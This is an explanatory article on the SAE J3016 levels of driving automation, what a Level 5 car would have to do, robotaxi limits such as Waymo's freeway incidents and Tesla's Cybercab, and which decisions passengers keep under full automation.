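# The SAE levels of driving automation and what Level 5 means for human control

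## What are the SAE levels, and how is a level assigned?

The SAE levels of driving automation sort vehicles' driving features into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, according to which parts of driving a machine takes over from a person. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, while at Level 5 a machine does it all, on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage. SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, publishes the scheme as document J3016. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

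Some people object to Level 5 on moral grounds. They argue that if no person drives, no person decides what happens when lives are at stake, and people lose a decision that was theirs by right. Whether that is true depends on which parts of driving the levels assign to the automated system, and J3016 defines driving more narrowly than most people do.

### Which part of driving the levels cover

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided the effort of driving into three kinds, and SAE International builds on his division. Strategic effort is planning the trip, including whether to go, when, where and by what route. Tactical effort is handling the car in traffic, such as choosing a speed, checking the mirrors or deciding to overtake. Operational effort is making small, split-second corrections to steering, brake and accelerator to stay in lane or avoid something that has suddenly appeared.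 Drivers make most of these corrections without thinking.

The dynamic driving task is the tactical and operational work of driving, performed in real time, and excludes the strategic part. SAE lists six subtasks: steering; accelerating and braking; monitoring the surroundings; responding to objects and events; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures. SAE groups monitoring and responding as "object and event detection and response", which means watching the road and acting on what one sees.

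Deciding to brake for a child who runs into the road is part of the dynamic driving task, but deciding to set out for the hospital in a snowstorm is not. All six levels concern only the driving task. SAE treats the destination and route as the user's choice, even when navigation software helps with it. In a taxi or delivery fleet, the user who sets the trip's purpose may be a dispatcher rather than the person on board.

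The levels also cover only sustained work, in which a system keeps doing its part of the driving task between events as well as during them. Automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and lane keeping assistance, which nudges a drifting car back, act only briefly and leave the driver's job unchanged, so they do not raise a car above Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed but does not react to the car ahead. Adaptive cruise control, which slows down to keep a gap, is Level 1.

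An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a maker designed a feature to work, such as places, types of road, weather, light, speeds and times of day. It can be very narrow, as in SAE's example of a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. Each feature has a single domain, which can combine many conditions, and works as designed only when all of them hold. A brief lapse in one condition doesn't necessarily count as leaving the domain. For example, if lane markings fade for a short stretch, a motorway feature that depends on them may continue with the help of a digital map or the car in front, and stop operating only if the markings stay missing.

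Fallback is the response when the system can no longer perform the dynamic driving task, either because something has failed or because the vehicle is leaving its domain. A person who performs the fallback may take the wheel and continue the journey. A system that performs it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At best, the car pulls onto the hard shoulder, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help, but sometimes it can only stop in its lane. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. A system may drive well for hours and still have no reliable way to get the car to safety when a sensor fails.

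### Five questions and six levels

With those terms in hand the sorting is fairly mechanical. SAE International uses five criteria, which work as questions in this order:

1. Does the feature control either steering or speed on a sustained basis?
2. Does it control both at the same time?
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Does an operational design domain limit it?

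The first question a feature fails determines its level, from Level 0 for the first question to Level 3 for the fourth. A feature that passes all four is Level 4 if its domain is limited and Level 5 if its domain is unlimited.

| Level and SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who handles failure | Domain | Role of the person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
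| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
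| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

SAE's main distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Features at Level 2 and below support a person who is still driving. From Level 3 up, SAE calls the equipment an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that can perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis.

The last two rows, Levels 4 and 5, matter more for human control, though, and they differ only in the domain. The person on board is a passenger in both, which J3016 defines as someone in the vehicle who has no role in operating it. The person's duty to drive or stand by therefore ends at Level 4, and Level 5 removes only the limits on where and when that holds. If something of moral importance disappears when a car needs no human driver, it should already disappear at Level 4, inside the domain.

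### Three features worked through

Adaptive cruise control manages a car's speed, and lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Either feature used alone is Level 1, because it controls only speed or only steering. Using both at once is Level 2. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same example but pairs adaptive cruise control with lane keeping assistance, which J3016 leaves out because it acts only momentarily.

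The pair can detect the lane lines and the car in front, but it does not reach Level 3 because there are other events it cannot recognise or respond to, and the driver has to cover those. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, put Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise at Level 2 for the same reason, in an interview with Brooke and Visnic (2021) published in *SAE revises levels of driving automation*. General Motors designed Super Cruise for use with the hands off the wheel, but the system does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. The person behind the wheel is therefore still driving, and must watch the road and be ready for another car cutting in or a load falling off a lorry.

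A motorway traffic-jam feature performs the entire dynamic driving task in dense, slow traffic, so the first three answers are yes. Suppose it reaches a crash where emergency crews are waving cars off at the next exit, which it cannot handle. It alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and drives round the scene. This is Level 3, and the person is a fallback-ready user, who need not watch the road but must take over when asked. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which people notice going off even if they weren't watching it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's reference page on the levels, *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, names Honda as the first maker to sell a Level 3 car, in 2021.

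A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it alerts the person to take over. Wendling added that it makes no sense to hand over the task in the middle of an emergency, so the system must first handle anything urgent and safety-critical itself. She told Brooke and Visnic that German law already required this.

The traffic-jam feature may still be Level 3 even if it is improved to pull over by itself when nobody answers the alert. Level 4 requires that the system can reach a minimal risk condition whenever the need arises within its domain, so a feature that can do this most of the time but relies on a person for the rest remains Level 3. Wendling's example is a failure on a bridge that has no hard shoulder. A stop in the lane can count as a minimal risk condition at Level 4. At Level 3, SAE calls the same stop, after a user has ignored the alert, a failure mitigation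 strategy and treats it as a function of the vehicle, outside the automated driving system. Two traffic-jam features could behave identically for months and have different levels because only one is designed to depend on a person.

The robotaxi that works in one city is the easiest of the three to classify. It is Level 4 because it steers, controls its speed, watches the road and handles its own failures, but only within a limited domain. Božović (2026) gives the same level to the driverless taxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. Removing the steering wheel or adding a second city would not make the robotaxi Level 5. SAE explicitly rejects the phrase "fully automated" for such vehicles because only a Level 5 vehicle could take people who cannot drive everywhere that an ordinary car takes those who can. If the design relies even occasionally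 on a remote employee, rather than the car, to perform the fallback, SAE puts the feature at Level 3.

### Four rules that readers often miss

SAE levels apply to features, not cars. A single car might offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and it is at Level 0 when they are all switched off. The level at any moment depends on which feature is running. For that reason, SAE International discourages phrases such as "automated vehicle" and "self-driving car". A dedicated vehicle is an exception because its automated driving system drives it on every trip, so the vehicle and the feature have the same level. For other vehicles, "a Level 4 car" is shorthand for a car with its Level 4 feature switched on.

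The maker assigns a feature's level. SAE holds that nobody could specify a complete set of tests to verify it, because the level reflects how the maker intended to divide the work of driving between person and machine. Makers usually base the level on what they know from design, development and testing. So a feature designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 because it meets one road it cannot handle. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user, but is failing to perform that role. A prototype robotaxi is Level 4 if its maker intends to produce a Level 4 vehicle, even while a test driver supervises every move as a Level 2 driver would.

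So a level is weak evidence of how well a system drives. A maker who called a poor system Level 5 would have misjudged or misrepresented its abilities, but J3016 contains no procedure for finding that out. In the interview with Brooke and Visnic, Wendling said that outside pressures keep the labels accurate, because a company that promised Level 3 and delivered Level 2 would face serious liability and its competitors would probably expose it. That seems plausible for features on sale, but it is less reassuring for features that a company has only announced.

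The level numbers name categories and do not rank them. This is probably the rule people break most often, because numbers look like a ranking. SAE International says that Level 4 is not inherently better or more sophisticated than Level 3, and its best example is the airport shuttle. Driverless shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. A level alone gives little information about the technology, so SAE asks for both the level and the domain in any accurate description of a feature, except at Levels 0 and 5, where there is no domain to give.

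The levels are categories, so nothing lies between them. Even so, City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* lists "L2.9 smart driving" among the slogans of Chinese carmakers, and suppliers elsewhere have advertised "Level 2+". Wendling replied to such labels that the person in the driver's seat either has to stay attentive or does not. A feature that does all the driving but needs someone watching in case it makes a mistake is Level 2. A driver who believes the car is almost at Level 3 may watch the road much less closely. Kim and colleagues found that the levels are still widely read as a scale on which higher is better.

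J3016 is a voluntary technical standard and imposes no legal duty. SAE International describes it as a convention based on reasoned agreement. Failing to meet the definition of Level 4 does not in itself make a feature unsafe or put it in breach of any rule. "Driver" and "operator" may also have different meanings in the standard and in a statute, so a person SAE counts as a passenger might still be the driver in law.

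J3016 supplies only the vocabulary for the levels, but governments can attach duties to them, and some have. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems in August 2026. According to City News Service, it is one of two standards. The one for Level 2 takes effect in January 2027 and the one for Levels 3 and 4 in July 2027, and carmakers will bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4.

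### Where the levels came from

In 2013 the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation that contained a set of levels. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued its own scheme the same year, with levels from 0 to 4. SAE's task force studied the German levels, discussed them with BASt and largely adopted them, changing the names and adding supporting definitions. It also added Level 5, which BASt's scheme lacked, for a system that drives wherever a person could. The international association of car manufacturers later added a matching sixth level to its version of the German scheme.

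The first version of J3016 appeared on 16 January 2014 as SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014). It was only an information report, and it gave detailed definitions for just the top three levels. It also did not include the concept of an operational design domain. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a short summary of that edition, instead uses the term "driving modes" for situations such as merging on to an expressway or driving slowly in a traffic jam, and describes Level 5 as a system that covers all of them. The idea of Level 5 has otherwise changed little. Even in 2014, a Level 5 system had to handle the range of conditions that a human driver can manage.

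The second edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), was issued as a recommended practice, a higher status than the first edition had. It defined all six levels in detail but kept the old numbers and the distinctions they were based on. By then governments had begun to rely on the levels, including the US Department of Transportation, which used them in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. In the view of the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, that policy made J3016 the de facto global standard. SAE revised the document again in June 2018.

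That year SAE also formed a joint working group with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which produced the April 2021 edition. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that the group removed much of the North American jargon, sharpened the difference between Levels 3 and 4, and wrote definitions for the remote help people give driverless vehicles, which she called one of the thorniest issues it faced. ISO published the same text that August, with minor editorial differences, as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) is a companion document for trucks and buses above 10,000 pounds.

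As of December 2026, SAE International lists no edition of J3016 later than April 2021, and ISO still offers its first edition. Work on a joint replacement began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. The page lists the planned document as ISO/SAE CD TS 22736, where "CD" means committee draft.

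## What would a Level 5 car have to do, and does one exist?

A Level 5 car would have to drive itself wherever and whenever an ordinary driver could. As of December 2026, no company operates one. The robotaxis that carry passengers in American cities often have nobody in the driver's seat, and some have no steering wheel, but they are Level 4 at most because each works only in places and conditions that its operator has chosen.

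### The definition, clause by clause

SAE International defines Level 5 as an automated driving system's "sustained and unconditional" performance of the entire dynamic driving task and the fallback. The Level 4 definition is the same except that it replaces "unconditional" with "ODD-specific", meaning tied to an operational design domain. In the Level 5 definition, "unconditional" doesn't mean that the car can always drive.

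A Level 5 system must be able to drive on-road anywhere in its region of the world, in all the conditions in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive a conventional vehicle. The manufacturer cannot design in limits on weather, time of day or geography within that region. "On-road" refers to publicly accessible roads, including car parks and private campuses that admit the public, so a Level 5 car need not drive off-road. SAE uses the typically skilled driver to define the range of conditions, and doesn't set a crash rate or pass mark for how well the car must drive.

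A Level 5 car may pull over and wait when conditions are too bad for any driver. SAE's examples are a white-out snowstorm, flooded roads and glare ice. The car still has to recognise that a road is impassable before driving into it, which can be difficult. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's robotaxis could not be relied on to do so. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that on faster roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane that was possibly impassable, but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

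Another exception allows a Level 5 system to drive on every road in the United States but stay out of Canada and Mexico because the law forbids it there or the business case is poor. SAE International concedes that the literal requirement might otherwise be impossible to meet. A car does not automatically drop to Level 4 because it cannot handle one road or has a rare catastrophic failure. If the system loses both its main and backup power, the vehicle may stop where it is, and SAE treats that case as outside the levels.

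The exception for business reasons makes it hard for an outsider to tell Level 5 from Level 4. SAE notes that the limits of a Level 4 domain can also reflect business considerations, such as where the revenue is. Two robotaxis might keep to the same city for the same commercial reason, even though one is Level 4 and the other Level 5. Only the Level 5 system could drive beyond the boundary if the company let it, and an outsider cannot see that by watching the cars.

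### Why a missing steering wheel is not enough

T3's *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered* calls Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, the first Level 5 vehicle open to the public. The reviewer bases this on the missing steering wheel. He puts Tesla's Model Y robotaxis at a lower level solely because they still have one, even though it does not work. Yet he also says that both kinds of car are allowed to operate only within a defined area.

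A car without a steering wheel is not necessarily Level 5. The missing wheel shows that nobody on board can drive, but not where the system can. Inside its domain, a Level 4 car drives just as independently as a Level 5 car would. A Level 5 car could also keep its steering wheel for owners who sometimes want to drive.

The Cybercab's own domain is small. *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (Moon, 2026) reported the launch on 4 September. The first rides covered limited areas of Austin, Texas, according to *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (Teslarati, 2026). Dallas followed on 19 November. *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) noted that these are still the only two cities with Cybercabs. Tesla has also begun inviting some customers to buy one, with the first deliveries planned for December and centred on Austin.

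Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, as saying that there was "no fundamental reason" for the limit to Austin. He said Tesla had only a limited number of cabs and wanted to fill one city with them first. The expansion to Dallas partly supports this commercial explanation, but adding cities only enlarges the Cybercab's operating domain. To make the Cybercab Level 5, Tesla would have to claim that the car could already drive in a Minnesota winter and on unfamiliar mountain roads, and that Tesla was not operating it there for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

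Other robotaxis have the same kind of limits. Motional, another developer, launched driverless rides in Las Vegas in December. Waymo, the market leader, operates in 13 areas according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, or 15 according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

### How Waymo gained and lost the freeways

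Waymo's domain grew quickly at first. On 12 November 2025 it became the first company to offer driverless rides on US freeways, in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Nine days later California enlarged the area where Waymo's cars were allowed to drive. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that they had previously been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and an area mainly within the Los Angeles city limits. Freeway service later reached Miami and Austin.

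NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, lists 13 incidents at roadworks in spring 2026. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

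Waymo restricted freeway driving after each cluster and then recalled 3,871 vehicles. Such a recall is usually a software update, and the cars can stay in service. Waymo designed the new software to recognise roadworks better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Despite the fix, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November the company narrowed the cars' operating scope to keep them away from closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported that three more cars drove into a coned-off stretch on 9 November. This was apparently the closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 10 November, according to Rivers,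 a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department stressed that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction, and after Waymo had made corrections in response to similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The order applies only in California, but on 17 November Waymo said it was suspending freeway rides in all its other markets too. Rides on surface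 streets continued, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

Two recalls followed on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo had finished the update for this second fault on 6 November. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes a crash that the same fault caused in May. A Waymo stopped correctly at an officer's signal, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

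Waymo's cars were Level 4 throughout. Their passengers had no driving duties on the freeway in October and have none on surface streets now. Only the domain changed, and people at either Waymo or the state regulator made that change. Waymo had made a similar change after the flooding fault. NHTSA recorded that the company's interim remedy was to tighten the cars' weather limits and update their maps.

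A typically skilled driver can get past freeway roadworks. If a company keeps its cars off freeways because they can't, it has restricted them to an operational design domain, so they are not Level 5. Legal bans are harder to classify. SAE's exception covers a law that bars a capable car, but California acted because it judged that these cars were not capable.

### Why no set of tests can verify it

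A limited domain lets a maker leave out situations the system can't yet handle. A Level 5 car would have to handle them all, including those that change from hour to hour, such as roadworks. According to Infobae, Level 4 cars rely on detailed maps prepared in advance, which a sudden change to the road can make wrong. The cameras and laser sensors must then interpret displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures. The crash at the junction involved a different skill. The car had read the officer's signal correctly but lacked the ordinary assumption that "stop" still applies when a lorry gets in the way.

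Each such situation is rare and so hard to find by testing. Waymo recorded 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days with 4,488 cars. If these had been spread evenly across the fleet, a ten-car trial over the same period would have had about a one in forty chance of encountering even one. If a hazard turns up on average once in ten million miles, a million-mile trial will miss it about nine times out of ten. A longer trial is more likely to encounter any particular hazard, but there will always be rarer hazards that it is likely to miss.

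SAE acknowledges that tests cannot conclusively verify any feature's level, but the problem is worse at Level 5. Testers of a Level 4 feature can list the roads, speeds and weather it should handle, and if they miss something, the operator can withdraw, as Waymo did. No such list can be complete for a Level 5 feature, because its domain is unlimited. A failed test would not be conclusive either, because one unmanageable road does not disqualify a feature from Level 5.

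Software fixes also need to be verified. The Straits Times reported that federal investigators were asking whether a 2025 software update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

Human drivers aren't tested on every road either, but examiners can rely on a century of experience of how people who pass a short test drive elsewhere. A very long record might justify comparable trust in a Level 5 system, and Tesla has acknowledged that full autonomy depends on far exceeding human reliability over billions of miles. Such a record could be reason enough to let the car drive anywhere, but it would not prove that the car can handle every condition a person can.

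### Forecasts of Level 5

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made the best-known forecasts. In October 2014 he thought that by about 2023 people could get into a car, go to sleep and wake up at their destination. A year later he expected full autonomy in about three years, and two months after that he expected it in about two. In October 2016 he set a goal of a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, with no one touching the controls, but the drive did not take place.

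From 2019 to 2023, Elon Musk's target for full self-driving was usually the end of the current year. In July 2020 he was confident that Tesla would have "the basic functionality for level five autonomy" complete that year. In July 2023 he expected full self-driving, "maybe what you would call four or five", within months. Tesla had not achieved it by either date. Musk's wording explains some of the gap between his predictions and the results, since a system may have the basic functionality to attempt any trip long before anyone can safely leave it unsupervised. He had made nearly the same point in 2017, when he said that a car that crashed one time in a thousand would still not be safe enough to fall asleep in.

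Musk's forecasts of driverless taxis in particular cities, which would be Level 4, have been more accurate, though they often came true late or with qualifications. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, the month he had promised, but with a safety monitor in the car. By April 2026, according to Teslarati, it was running Model Y robotaxis in Dallas unsupervised. In January 2026 he said he expected Tesla's fully autonomous vehicles to reach at least a quarter of the United States, and perhaps half, by the end of the year, if regulators agreed. On 19 November Kothari counted eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's cars still had drivers supervising them.

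## Which decisions does Level 5 leave to people?

At Level 5, people would still decide whether to travel, when to leave and where to go. They would also switch the system on, and could ask it to stop or, in some cars, ask to drive. They wouldn't decide how the car handles traffic, and they might have to wait before they could take over. All of this is already true at Level 4 within the system's operational design domain.

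### Where authority shifts

SAE International lists in J3016 what the person and the system each do at every level. The person's side comes down to this:

| Level | What the person must do while the feature is on | Who decides whether and how to reach a safe stop | What happens when the person asks the system to switch off | Where a person must drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive | The person | No system to switch off | Everywhere |
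| 1 and 2 | Do the rest of the driving and supervise the system | The person | It switches off at once | Everywhere |
| 3 | Respond to an alert or an obvious failure | The person | It switches off at once | Outside the domain, and inside it after an alert or failure |
| 4 | Nothing | The system | It may delay | Outside the domain |
| 5 | Nothing | The system | It may delay | Nowhere |

At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides when to use the system and can take over at any moment. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but it must still disengage as soon as the person requests it, because that person is the backup. SAE gives the example of a broken suspension component, which the system may not be monitoring, so the person dealing with the failure has to be able to take control immediately.

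At Level 4 the system is its own backup, so that reason no longer applies. The person may ask the system to disengage, but unlike a Level 3 system, it may delay. It disengages only once it has brought the car to a minimal risk condition or a driver is performing the driving task.

SAE's entries for Level 5 are almost word for word the same as those for Level 4, but mainly leave out what happens when the car reaches the limit of its operating domain. A Level 4 motorway feature may prompt the passenger to resume driving as the motorway ends, and someone has to drive for the trip to continue. If the passenger is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe stop. SAE doesn't call this prompt a "request to intervene", its term for the Level 3 alert, because safety doesn't depend on the passenger's response.

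So the loss of authority people usually associate with Level 5 happens at Level 4. Level 5 only removes the remaining places and conditions in which a person must drive. This gives people who can't drive more decision-making power. A blind man who lives ten miles from the motorway would get little use from a Level 4 motorway feature, but a Level 5 car could take him from his door.

### What people keep

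J3016 leaves four kinds of decision with people at Level 5:

- **The trip.** The user decides whether, when and where to go.
- **Switching the system on.** Someone also checks beforehand that the vehicle is ready for the road, though SAE allows for a different person or organisation to do this.
- **Asking for a stop.** When a user asks, the system performs the fallback and brings the car to a minimal risk condition.
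- **Asking to drive.** This exists only if the maker has built the car for it.

People decide whether to make a trip, but a Level 5 system can end it early. Suppose a mother sets out to take a sick child to hospital as a snowstorm begins. If the storm becomes a white-out, the system may pull over and wait. It determines whether anyone could reasonably drive any further, even if she thinks the trip is worth the risk. Whether she can overrule it depends on the design of the car.

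A dual-mode vehicle can make complete trips either driverless or with a human driver. SAE puts a Level 5 car in this class if its owner can choose at any time to engage the system or drive. The maker of a dedicated vehicle may leave out the steering wheel and pedals or disable them in normal use. In the snowstorm, the mother could ask a dual-mode car to let her drive, but in a dedicated vehicle she could only wait or get out.

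### One emergency in two cars

A passenger on a motorway might see a ladder coming loose on the lorry ahead and believe the car hasn't detected it. At Level 3, they could take the wheel and start driving immediately.

A passenger in a dual-mode car at Level 4 or 5 can ask to drive, but how the system hands over control depends on driving conditions. SAE gives two examples, both for Level 4 features. In a tight curve, the system may hand over gradually, as the person's steering shows that they are fully engaged in driving. In a fast convoy with small gaps between vehicles, the system may first take the car out of the convoy, because people may not be able to drive safely that close together. In both cases, if a ladder falls onto the road before the passenger has taken over, the system determines whether the car brakes or swerves.

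A dedicated vehicle without controls gives the passenger even less control. SAE International suggests that it might have an emergency stop lever. If the passenger pulls it, the system either reaches a minimal risk condition, for example on an adjacent hard shoulder, or stops the car in its path. The passenger can decide that the car will stop but not where, and cannot steer round the ladder. Stopping in a live motorway lane also carries risks.

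The two kinds of car hardly differ in a slower emergency. A passenger with chest pains needs to change the destination to a hospital, and a manufacturer can let the passenger do that in either kind.

### Why a maker may forbid takeover

Besides allowing a delay, SAE lets the maker of a Level 4 or 5 system forbid users from performing the fallback at all, in order to reduce the risk of a crash. J3016 requires a Level 3 user to be qualified, able to drive and receptive to alerts, but it makes no such assumption about a passenger. A car that always gave up control on request might therefore give it to a passenger who is a child, is drunk or has just woken up.

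But a passenger will sometimes notice something the system has missed, and a ban on takeovers keeps them from acting on it. Whether the ban saves lives depends on how often passengers would prevent crashes by intervening and how often they would cause them. SAE doesn't estimate either. It leaves the choice to the maker, so a Level 5 car could refuse a takeover, delay it for any length of time, or hand over control instantly. How much a passenger can do therefore depends more on the car's design than on whether it is Level 4 or Level 5.

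Even a dedicated vehicle may sometimes have a human driver, and SAE's examples are system failures, brief departures from the domain, and moving the vehicle around a depot. Tesla's Cybercab has on-screen controls for such cases, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*. They are meant for the emergency services, who call Tesla and show a badge to unlock them. Two people who found the joystick on the touchscreen couldn't move their cars with it.

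### When a fleet operator chooses the trip

SAE notes that in a ride-hailing or delivery fleet, software rather than a passenger may also choose the timing, the route and even the destination of a trip. A dispatcher or the fleet company defines the purposes that these choices serve. Software could select a parcel van's stops for a whole day with nobody on board and nobody approving each stop.

A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination, but only from the places the operator serves. The operator engages the driving system before the car reaches the passenger, so the car is already driving itself when the passenger taps "Start ride". SAE's list of fleet operations also includes authorising each trip and selecting its route.

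The operator can also refuse a passenger or end the ride. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) bars children under 13. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, warns in its *Rider Manual* (2025) that it may end a ride if passengers don't keep their seatbelts fastened.

An ordinary taxi firm also has many of these powers. It sets the area it serves, and its drivers choose the route and can turn people away. In a driverless taxi, however, nobody in the car can drive it, so a passenger has no one on board to persuade.

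### Why the standard avoids "autonomous" and "control"

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" when describing who does what. Robotics and AI researchers have long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but popular use broadened it to mean little more than "automated". SAE objects that this broader use hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help, such as data from elsewhere, in which case SAE would call it cooperative. People also use the word inconsistently. Some reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some US states have defined it in law as roughly Level 3 and above.

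SAE's other objection to the word "autonomous", which is closer to the moral debate, is that autonomy in law means self-government, and even the most advanced systems don't govern themselves. SAE says they run on algorithms and "otherwise obey the commands of users".

That last phrase is hard to reconcile with the rest of J3016. A system that may delay a passenger's request to drive, or that its maker has built to refuse one, doesn't simply obey the passenger. The phrase makes more sense if "users" includes dispatchers, as it does in SAE's definitions, and if the algorithms stand for decisions engineers made earlier. On that reading, the car still follows human instructions, but they may not come from anyone inside it.

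Engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by "control". In law alone, "control", "actual physical control" and "ability to control" can have distinct meanings, none of which has much to do with an engineer's control loop. SAE warns that saying a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest "the loss of all human authority", and it prefers to state who performs the dynamic driving task. For anyone who must use the word, SAE quotes B. W. Smith's advice, from the 2015 chapter *Engineers and Lawyers Should Speak the Same Robot Language*, to spell out first what the human designer has determined and what authority each person or computer has over the rest.

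The warning is fair but incomplete. A passenger who picks the destination and can ask for a stop has some authority. But it would be equally misleading to conclude that this authority covers whatever matters at a given moment, since choosing the destination doesn't help in the ladder emergency.

### What robotaxi passengers can do

Robotaxi passengers already have the role that a Level 5 passenger would have, and their main power is to ask for a stop.

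In a Waymo, passengers can tap "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen, and the car looks for a safe place to stop. They may also use the seat and window controls, but all other controls are "off-limits", according to Waymo's *In-car features*. They can call a support employee, and Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* adds that they can change the destination or add stops during the trip. Zoox has a similar button, but an employee first speaks to the passengers to confirm the request. Zoox warns that the car may not pull over immediately.

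The Cybercab comes closest to having the emergency lever that SAE describes. It has a "Pull Over" button on the touchscreen and a physical "STOP" button in the ceiling. Tesla designed both to make the car pull over as soon as it safely can. If the car doesn't stop, or the passenger is in imminent danger, they can pull the door lever firmly all the way up. The car then ends the trip and stops in its lane. At high speed, though, Tesla says the lever may only make the car pull over, so the system still controls how the car stops.

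These controls let a passenger decide to stop, but the system picks the place, and passengers don't always agree with its choice. In *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, Potter relays one passenger's account. Clarkson, a British broadcaster, complained that a Cybercab in Texas drove past his destination. He said it passed several spots that looked fine to him, despite a message that it was searching for a safe place to pull over.

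Becky Navarro had the opposite complaint in Austin in April 2025. She said her Waymo stopped on a highway, with cars honking behind it, and would neither move nor let her group out. Waymo replied that the passengers had pressed "Pull over", that the car had stopped beside a pavement on a 30 mph road, and that they could have left at any time, according to IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street*.

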